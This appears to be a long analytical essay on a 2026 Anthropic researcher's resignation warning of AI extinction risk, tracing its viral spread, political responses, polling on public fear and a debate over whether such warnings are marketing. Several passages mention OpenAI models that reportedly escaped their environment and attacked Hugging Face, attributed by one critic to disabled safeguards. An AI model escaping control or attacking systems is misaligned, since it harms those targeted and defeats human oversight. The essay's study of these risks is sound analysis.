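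3. The people building AI sincerely believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", though many executives tone this down in public.
4. People at Anthropic understand the danger but carry on because they expect nobody else to act responsibly.
5. A private company shouldn't take such a gamble on everyone's behalf.
6. Avoiding it may require costly measures, "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

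Coxon also urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Eighty-three minutes after Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. The timing of his reply comes from the posts' identification numbers, which include the time of posting. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, dates the reply to the following day, which it already was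 in Europe.

Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

### From Congress to Amodei's partial agreement

On Wednesday 9 September, Coxon gave an interview to Axios, and a Wikipedia article about him appeared. By that afternoon, members of Congress from both parties had responded. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, who accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed a call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for colleagues. Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous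 and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

Cruz's response is the most surprising, because Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and Lieu's idea wasn't new either. The midterm elections were eight weeks away and AI was a central issue, so politicians had a strong reason to respond quickly. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The White House, by contrast, had won the G20 countries' support for lighter regulation the week before.

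Coxon kept giving interviews. He told CBS News that a very advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us". In a Time interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued on 12 September that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He also called the pace of progress a warning sign (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). On 13 September he accused the industry of lying about the risks for too long (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). According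 to paddo, he told CNN the same day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought developers might have to stop improving their models for a time. In an essay he had just published, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also didn't want private companies to make these decisions, but as paddo reads Amodei's essay, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

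News outlets reported view counts for Coxon's first post throughout this period. The earliest is in Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, published on the conservative site The Daily Wire. Others appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reports the interview with Coxon, and in Forlini (2026), published in Fortune.

| Date | Views (millions) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
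| 9 September, morning | 86 | Harding |
| 9 September, later in the day | more than 115 | Axios |
| 10 September, about 36 hours after the post | 142 | Axios |
| 10 September, late afternoon in New York | more than 150 | Forlini |
| 13 September, morning | 169 | paddo |

Half of the 169 million views came by the first morning and about 90% within two days, nearly the same pattern as Shumer's essay. Zeteo's copy of a post by Coxon shows 24.1 million views, which must date from the first hours or belong to another post in the thread. Some writers counted views as people, as they had with Shumer's essay. Lichtenberg (2026) refers to "over 100 million accounts" in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

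### Was the public readier than before?

Other researchers had left frontier labs with public warnings, but far fewer people noticed. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million in the same amount of time.

These gaps could arise without the public becoming 28 or 150 times as receptive, because reposts lead to more reposts. Suppose 100,000 people initially see a post, and every 100 views lead, through reposts, to 80 more. The post ends up with 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500,000 views. If every 100 views lead to 99 more, it ends up with 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10 million. People in the second case are only about a quarter more inclined to pass the post on, but it gets 20 times as many views. Real networks are messier, partly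 because X also recommends posts, but luck or a modest change in mood or wording could still have made an enormous difference to the number of views.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that this warning spread further than earlier ones because the public mood had changed. He links the change to two events in 2026: OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He argues that fear then spread because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. Coxon gave Wired a similar explanation, calling it "a question of timing" and pointing to the recent escapes.

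Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres. Several pollsters found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not good. People angry about a data centre were presumably more willing to hear bad news about the companies behind it, though no poll tested whether they were the ones sharing Coxon's post.

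Some evidence fits this account badly. Most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer had never heard of the Hugging Face incident, so it may have prepared reporters and politicians more than the general public. More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, some far more senior than Coxon, also signed a warning in July, after the incident, but no comparable reaction followed.

Shumer's essay and Sharma's resignation appeared within two days of each other in February 2026, so the public was equally ready for both. But the texts were very different, and the essay got about 80 times as many views. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) describes Sharma's letter as reflective and poetic, with references to Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. The letter warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only of AI. Coxon, by contrast, named two companies, accused them of gambling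 with people's lives and gave a date.

That supports the second half of Lambert's explanation, that fear is a simple story, better than the first. But Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article was just as simple and even more frightening, and it didn't cause a reaction like this one, even though it came up at a White House press briefing. So a stark message probably also needs a receptive public.

### Colleagues, campaigners and a podcast

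Paddo thinks the replies mattered more than the message. People inside the companies stayed silent after earlier resignations, but Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, and one gave a number. The blog post borrows the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade", in which people hide a belief until enough others reveal that they share it.

The timing fits this explanation, since most of the views came after Hubinger's reply. Hourly counts could show whether the post was already spreading fast before the reply, but the published figures begin the next morning. Hubinger's agreement made a better news story, and The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) put it in the headline. But someone scrolling past Coxon's first post wouldn't necessarily have seen the reply, so the reply may have influenced journalists and politicians more than it influenced the initial sharing.

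Paddo counts Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the people whose confirming statements turned the resignation into a disclosure. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Pachocki had warned on 7 September, the day before the thread, that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, so his warning was also part of the background. He also expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

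Planned publicity probably helped most at the beginning. Coxon was posting for the first time, so he probably had few followers, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety campaigners about his plan and asked them to spread the word, and that Sanders may have known too. But Sanders's post can't have caused the initial surge, because it came about 15 hours after the thread, when the first post already had tens of millions of views.

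Arranging coverage wasn't new, either. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public through an interview with the New York Times, and Shumer pitched his essay to Fortune before posting it. Planning can give a message its first readers, but it can't explain why this one reached so many more people than other planned messages. Lambert thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

The effect of the appearance on Rogan's programme is harder to assess. It put a similar warning before a very large audience on the same day, and Lambert admits that the two together look like a coordinated campaign, though the timing could also have been a coincidence. Any listeners who looked for more would have found Coxon's thread, but no published figures show how many did. The programme can't explain Hubinger's reply or the interest of politicians who were already working on AI.

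Several causes probably combined. A year of AI news made people more willing to share a warning, and Coxon's blunt wording made hers easy to share. The arranged publicity brought the first readers, and Hubinger made the story harder for reporters to ignore. One case can't show how much each contributed, so a better test would compare it with later resignations. A Free Press Journal headline reports that two Google DeepMind researchers quit with a similar warning. If the public's readiness was the main cause, warnings like theirs should also have spread unusually far, although they were no longer new.

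### The attacks on Coxon

Coxon's sudden fame led critics to examine his new account and his personal life, which Lambert calls scapegoating. Gizmodo joked in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* that his warning was best read by torchlight at a campfire. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", Coxon answered that the heads of the AI companies had said the same things in public.

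A more relevant criticism is that Coxon had spent little time at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been there four months, while paddo cites a report that he joined only in July. His phrase about three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic" is accurate but could easily suggest a long career at each. His short time there is a good reason not to treat him as an authority on Anthropic's inner workings, but it doesn't affect what Hubinger, Marks and Benton wrote about their own employer.

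Critics have long described AI companies' warnings as marketing, and Coxon denied in his thread that it was a stunt. He had less to gain than most insiders. By his account, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but a ban on improving models would hardly raise its value. He did gain attention and probably better job prospects, and he told Wired that he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing organisation.

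The most serious charge comes from Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on building human-level AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had feared AI for years and belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company. He also argues that Coxon chose his moment and used the movement's methods for attracting press coverage. Goertzel had at first believed the popular version of the story, in which a programmer looks at his work one day and becomes frightened. He still thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

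Goertzel's two points are compatible. A person who sincerely thinks that everyone may die has good reason to find a large newspaper, choose a good day and ask friends to share the post, but a cynic who wanted fame would do the same. The planning is therefore almost no evidence about which of them Coxon is. Giving up the shares is better evidence that he is sincere, because a cynic could have waited two months and kept them, but it doesn't show whether he is right about AI. A long-held fear would make the resignation less of a conversion story, though it could also explain the timing.

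Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly", unless he thinks that taking part in the race is irresponsible however carefully a company does it, as the rest of the thread suggests. He disclosed no hidden wrongdoing, although Axios calls him a whistleblower. He described an attitude, much of which Amodei and others had already expressed in public.

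### What changed as the message travelled

Many journalists reported the warning carefully. Huamani (2026) wrote for the Associated Press about concerns that AI could "elude human control", a broader and milder description than Coxon's own. Other accounts made the warning stronger.

| Original | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | The Week: the AI race "is accelerating towards human extinction by the end of the decade" | A possibility became a direction |
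| Hubinger: more than 10% "within the next decade" | paddo: "over 10% this decade" | The period shrank from ten years to about four |
| Hubinger: Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to have a plan | Stanciuc: Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one" | Doubt became certainty |

The dates are easy to confuse because Coxon and Hubinger both wrote about a decade, but Coxon meant the years up to about 2030 and Hubinger meant the years up to 2036. Hubinger gave no figure for the shorter period. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) kept the word "potential" but turned Coxon's deadline into "human extinction by 2030", which sounds more like a forecast.

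Hubinger's number also began to look like a research result, although he wrote "I personally think" and gave no calculation. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction this way. Stanciuc warns readers that the figure is a personal estimate, but in the same article calls Hubinger a "serving executive" who spoke "unprompted". Hubinger leads a research team and was replying to Coxon.

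Hubinger's 10% is a much stronger claim than the same number in the 2023 survey of researchers. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills every human within a decade. At least four in ten of the surveyed researchers gave 10% or more, but their figures include permanent disempowerment and aren't limited to ten years. Hubinger's job makes the estimate worth knowing, since few people see more of the problem. It is also a reason for caution, because people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to choose that job. Lambert thinks frontier lab employees, especially at Anthropic, live in an environment that distorts their forecasts.

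Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" has a similar weakness. Lambert believes a substantial group of lab employees share his views but isn't sure they are a majority. Readers who saw only the quotation could easily conclude that everyone at these companies sees a serious chance of death by 2030.

The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) made opinions look even more like findings. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news, and the resignation became an entry. The summary, labelled as AI-generated, is reasonably careful and says that superintelligent systems "could threaten humanity". But anyone who counts the entries without reading them would count two researchers' opinions alongside cases in which an AI system caused harm.

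The difference between extinction and lesser disasters also became less clear. Lambert considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the possibility that AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or cause a biological disaster. He thinks people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, and that the most extreme meaning reached the mass audience. Hubinger avoided this ambiguity by writing "kill all humans". People who find extinction absurd may dismiss the risk of cyberattacks as well. An attack that shut down hospitals for a month would be a catastrophe even if nearly everyone survived, and defending against it doesn't require agreement about superintelligence.

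Coxon's argument about who should decide received less attention than his prediction. Stanciuc explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, because of competitive pressure, which keeps researchers working on something they fear because a less careful rival might get there first. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could still agree that a private company shouldn't take that chance for everyone. But the sentence that Gizmodo calls his most powerful contains none of this, and in interviews Coxon often returned to the idea that AI could kill people.

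Coxon's proposed remedy went almost unnoticed. Forlini complained that he had failed to answer the most essential question, what people are supposed to do. The thread did suggest a temporary ban and ask researchers to press for different conditions, but the complaint is fairer as a description of what most people saw, since the 169 million views X counted were on the first post and the ban was in the sixth. Even someone who read all seven posts would have found little for the general public to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published ten days after the thread, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Coxon's.

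## Did the September 2026 warnings change public opinion?

Eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Politico published a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented the result as a sign that the public believed the industry's warnings. Two weeks after the Politico poll, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither poll included an earlier result for the same question, so they can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

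### Why the headline figures don't match

Pollsters had been asking Americans about extinction for more than three years before the warnings. YouGov began in April 2023, shortly after the pause letter. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a Yahoo News survey from October 2025, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers one from early summer 2026 for the magazine The Argument. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives the answers behind Politico's 63%. YouGov asked its old question again in September 2026 (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). It also ran a poll for The Economist (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

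| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults, opt-in panel | How concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults, opt-in panel | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
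| September 2026 | YouGov, opt-in panel | As in April 2023 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First, 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News, US adults | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
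| 18–21 September 2026 | Economist/YouGov, opt-in panel | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University, adults, telephone | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Differences in the polls' wording are much more likely than changes in opinion to explain why the headline figures for fear of extinction halved between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than doubled by September. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully tell The Argument that it is unlikely, tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and tell Quinnipiac University that it worries them a great deal. Some people may also think AI would "destroy humanity" if it ruined civilisation, even if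 many people survived.

Headline figures also depend on which answers the writer adds together. Politico's 63% falls to 37% without the people who called the risk "moderate", so "terrified" is a strong word for that majority. Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% if it includes only those who are very concerned.

People will also express some concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names. A second YouGov poll, in April 2023, listed nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, at 46%, far behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each, and 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Earlier in the same poll, only 43% had said they were concerned about human extinction.

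Smaller changes to a poll seem to matter less. Critics suspected that YouGov's first poll had primed people by mentioning the pause letter's fears before asking about extinction. In its second poll, YouGov moved the question about the letter later and let people answer that AI could not cause extinction, and 46% were again concerned. This is a good reason to trust comparisons that keep YouGov's wording, even when the surrounding questions differ.

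### Most of the measured rise came before September

YouGov's question has the longest record. The table adds results from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (%) |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46 |
| November 2023 | 43 |
| November to December 2024 | 36 |
| March 2025 | 37 |
| June 2025 | 43 |
| March to April 2026 | 45 |

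Concern fell by ten points after the spring of 2023 and then rose by nine, which brought it within a point of where it had started five months before Coxon's resignation. By YouGov's published margins of error, which treat its panel as a random sample, two of the smaller polls have to differ by five or six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall and the rise were both larger than that, but the two-point change from June 2025 to April 2026 could be chance.

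Gallup (2026) found a similar dip and recovery on a broader question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, before the September warnings. This makes it less likely that the pattern in YouGov's data comes from a quirk of its panel.

Only one complete pair of national figures comes from the same question asked shortly before and after 8 September. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53% in late September. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. If the warnings made people more pessimistic about AI in general, the effect was too small for this poll to detect. But the warnings were about extinction, which people can come to fear more without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives, so the result doesn't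 rule out an effect on that fear.

YouGov's September figures come closer to measuring that fear, and they allow a rough estimate for the country. Suppose liberals make up 30% of adults, conservatives 35% and everyone else 35%, and that the last group was still at 45%, the national figure from the spring:

0.30 × 61 + 0.35 × 44 + 0.35 × 45 ≈ 49%

If concern among everyone else had risen by ten points, the total would be 53%. The rise since April would then be four to eight points, and some of it could have happened over the summer, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The group sizes are assumptions, so the estimate gives only the likely scale of the change.

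Other signs also suggest a modest increase. YouGov's report on its poll for The Economist describes concerns as "rising quickly". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that people in Britain were more worried about AI's impact after the same warnings, though that is a wider subject than extinction.

SmarterArticles argues that the September warnings shifted public opinion and that "the belief rose on cue". It compares Yahoo's 53% with Politico's 63%, but these figures come from different pollsters, who used different wording and answer options. The warnings probably increased fear of extinction, but by far less than the 10-point gap suggests.

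### Liberals became more worried and conservatives didn't

In 2023, YouGov found that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) also found little difference between the parties in August 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

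The size of the new partisan gap depends on the question. Politico found that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The Economist's poll found a 24-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called AI's risks very serious. But the 17% who told Politico that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity were evenly divided between Harris and Trump voters.

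President Trump's remarks may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried when liberals did, since people often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. On 11 September he said that he had no concerns about extinction, and he soon began calling such fears a hoax. But Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans before he spoke. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Conservatives also did not adopt Trump's view, since about as many of them were concerned as in 2023.

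Another possibility is that people worry more when the other party holds the White House, which would help explain why liberals became more anxious under Trump. But if this were the main cause, conservatives should have been much more worried than liberals under Biden in 2023, and the difference was only three points.

Distrust of technology companies fits the timing better, since many Democrats campaigned against them and their data centres in 2026. People who already distrust a company may find it easier to fear its product, though none of the polls tests this.

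Part of the divide could also come from people who fear AI starting to call themselves liberals. This can't explain all of it, because even if every newcomer was worried and everyone who left was not, about a fifth of all liberals would have had to be replaced to produce a 19-point rise. YouGov keeps its panel members' earlier answers about their party, so it could group people by their 2024 answers and check whether the gap remains.

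### Slower, but not stopped

The warnings reached a public that already wanted stricter rules. In YouGov's poll from the spring of 2026, 48% said AI should be much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, had found large majorities for slow, regulated development a year before Coxon resigned. The very high figures from September therefore can't be credited to the warnings:

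- 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 74% thought it very important.
- 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.
- 81% thought safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% thought the reverse, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports.

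The last two questions are harder to agree to than a simple one about guardrails because they mention a downside, but it falls on companies or the country. Nobody asked respondents whether they would pay more for AI tools or wait two years for better ones.

Support for halting development is lower, and it depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico offered two positions, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should be paused to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four positions, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably choose slowing down if a poll offered it, which is also how CBS News summed up its own poll.

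Politico's 48% also doesn't show that support for a pause has fallen since 2023, because the earlier questions were different. In two polls in April 2023, YouGov found that between 57% and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Politico set no time limit and made people choose between a pause and AI's benefits.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 30% chose to stop AI development, so at least 43% were concerned but did not choose to stop it. Those answers can be consistent. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" may think the danger is real but remote, and many may believe that slower development would be safe enough. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own.

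Party matters more for support for a pause than for perceived risk. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue. Trump voters also favoured a pause, but more narrowly, by 44% to 40%, although the president was telling them that the important thing was to win.

### Fearing AI and using it anyway

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. 27% of voters held this belief, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters held the belief without ranking AI that high. That leaves only about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding.

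This question was asked three months before the warnings, and nobody seems to have repeated it since. The warnings may have made some of those voters care, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about the 63% and 73% figures.

Fear doesn't seem to keep people away from chatbots either. In the Yahoo survey, taken when 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In YouGov's second poll in 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age probably explains part of that difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned.

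SmarterArticles sees this as evidence that the belief doesn't lead people to act. If most Americans really thought AI would destroy humanity, it argues, there would be boycotts, enormous petitions and single-issue voters. The argument has some force, but its best evidence predates the September warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them. The London march of about 300 people, which it calls the most exact measure of the gap between belief and action, took place in February. The Gallup list of national worries, which didn't include AI, dates from March.

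Chatbot use is also a poor test of whether someone's fear of AI is sincere. Someone who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool without measurably affecting whether a company builds superintelligence. People who fear climate change still drive to work for a similar reason. Votes, donations and calls to politicians would be better evidence, because they are ways to ask for rules that bind everyone.

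### What AI did in the midterm elections

The first large test came on 3 November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Election results alone, however, do not establish that AI was decisive.

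Hashim (2026) disagrees in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. He thinks AI played a role but did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call the effect on congressional races unclear in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, even though the centre would benefit from the conclusion that AI decided votes.

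Much of the disagreement is about the 56% of voters who said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, a figure that *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) attributes to an NBC exit poll. It can't be compared directly with the 6% in The Argument's survey, because voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major. More of them said so about corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% would include a voter whose only complaint was the electricity bill.

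Campaign groups' results are no clearer. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by political committees focused on AI, $44.4 million of it from groups that want stricter rules. Two of these groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. This record is hard to interpret because campaigners look for opponents they can beat, so the races may not have been even. If each candidate already had a 90% chance of losing, all 11 would lose about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹) even if the campaigns had no effect.

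The data centre votes are the strongest evidence that feelings about AI led to action. They are weak evidence of fear of extinction, because people who voted against a nearby data centre had more immediate reasons, such as noise, water and power. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. A backlash over local effects may therefore slow AI more than fear of extinction has, even if few of these voters meant to slow it.

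The election may matter more for what politicians now do. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails and shouldn't have to wait until 2028 to get them. Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman, and election winners usually claim a mandate for their plans. The polls support her claim that voters want AI rules, but not that they voted to get them.

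### Had the fear faded by December?

There is no sign that the warnings changed public opinion, but there is also no good measurement. Quinnipiac University published the latest national figure on extinction on 30 September, and no pollster appears to have repeated the question since. Later polls covered related subjects, such as AI and data centres in November's exit poll. In early December, Transformer published a poll under the headline that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Support for slowing AI had therefore outlasted the headlines about Coxon, which is unsurprising because it predated them.

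YouGov's figure fell from 46% just after the pause letter of 2023 to 43% that November and 36% a year later. If concern fades at a similar pace this time, a poll in December 2026 would show little change, and the drop would appear in 2027 or 2028.

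## Are extinction warnings a sales pitch? The dispute over credibility

While pollsters were measuring Americans' fear of extinction in September 2026, several writers argued that this fear was good for business. The journalist Brian Merchant had made the same argument in the Los Angeles Times in 2023, writing that talk of AI doom was everywhere, exactly as OpenAI wanted. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes his reasoning that a company needn't worry about scaring off customers when it sells "the fearsome power that your service promises".

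By 2026 far more money was at stake, because OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public at very high valuations. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, added that stories about AI agents escaping attract press coverage and impress investors. Four fuller versions of this argument differ mainly on whether the people who give the warnings believe them.

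### Serazio: danger advertises the product

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that extinction warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". AI is extremely expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, so he reasons that the investment will pay off only if people use AI for nearly everything, which they will do only if they believe it is very capable. Warnings that AI could end civilisation encourage that belief, because a machine that powerful "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio accepts that the risks can also be real.

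His own research does not fit this theory well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In the adverts he describes, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. Companies seem to sell convenience in the messages they pay for. The warnings might work on investors instead of customers, but investors also have to consider that governments may ban or restrict a technology this dangerous.

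Nobody seems to have measured the effect on either group. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so researchers could check whether the price rises when the company's executives warn of catastrophe. They would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of announcements of more capable models, which often come at about the same time.

### Ball: insiders are poor judges of what AI will do

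The science writer Philip Ball (2026) doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical marketing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he believes that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but objects that journalists treat people who build AI as experts on what it will do to the world. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI model that had hacked Hugging Face. Ball says he could have made up that story with no inside knowledge. He adds that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%.

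Ball's longer article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. It has drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and on a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. He thinks these men now believe the myth themselves. The story serves the industry by making its products look like the work of genius and by shifting responsibility from companies to machines. The press widely reported that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

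Ball is right that Hubinger's number needs an explanation. His evidence that insiders forecast badly is weaker. He cites Demis Hassabis's prediction that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which sounds wildly optimistic, but the decade isn't over. A better example is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. Hinton expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them.

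Lambert thinks life inside the labs distorts people's judgement, but he also says the researchers who bet early on this kind of AI have been right about its abilities "again and again". He expects them to be wrong about self-improvement, because they underrate how much human work and judgement still limit progress. Their record is a reason to listen when they predict what the next models will be able to do. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and hospitals would cope, and the researchers' record is much weaker support for predictions about that.

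Mitchell's point doesn't weaken the extinction argument as much as Ball suggests. That argument never assumed that AI companies would be careful.

### Marcus: the missing step, and the money

Gary Marcus also considers the insiders sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he calls Coxon's thread useful evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but he makes two objections.

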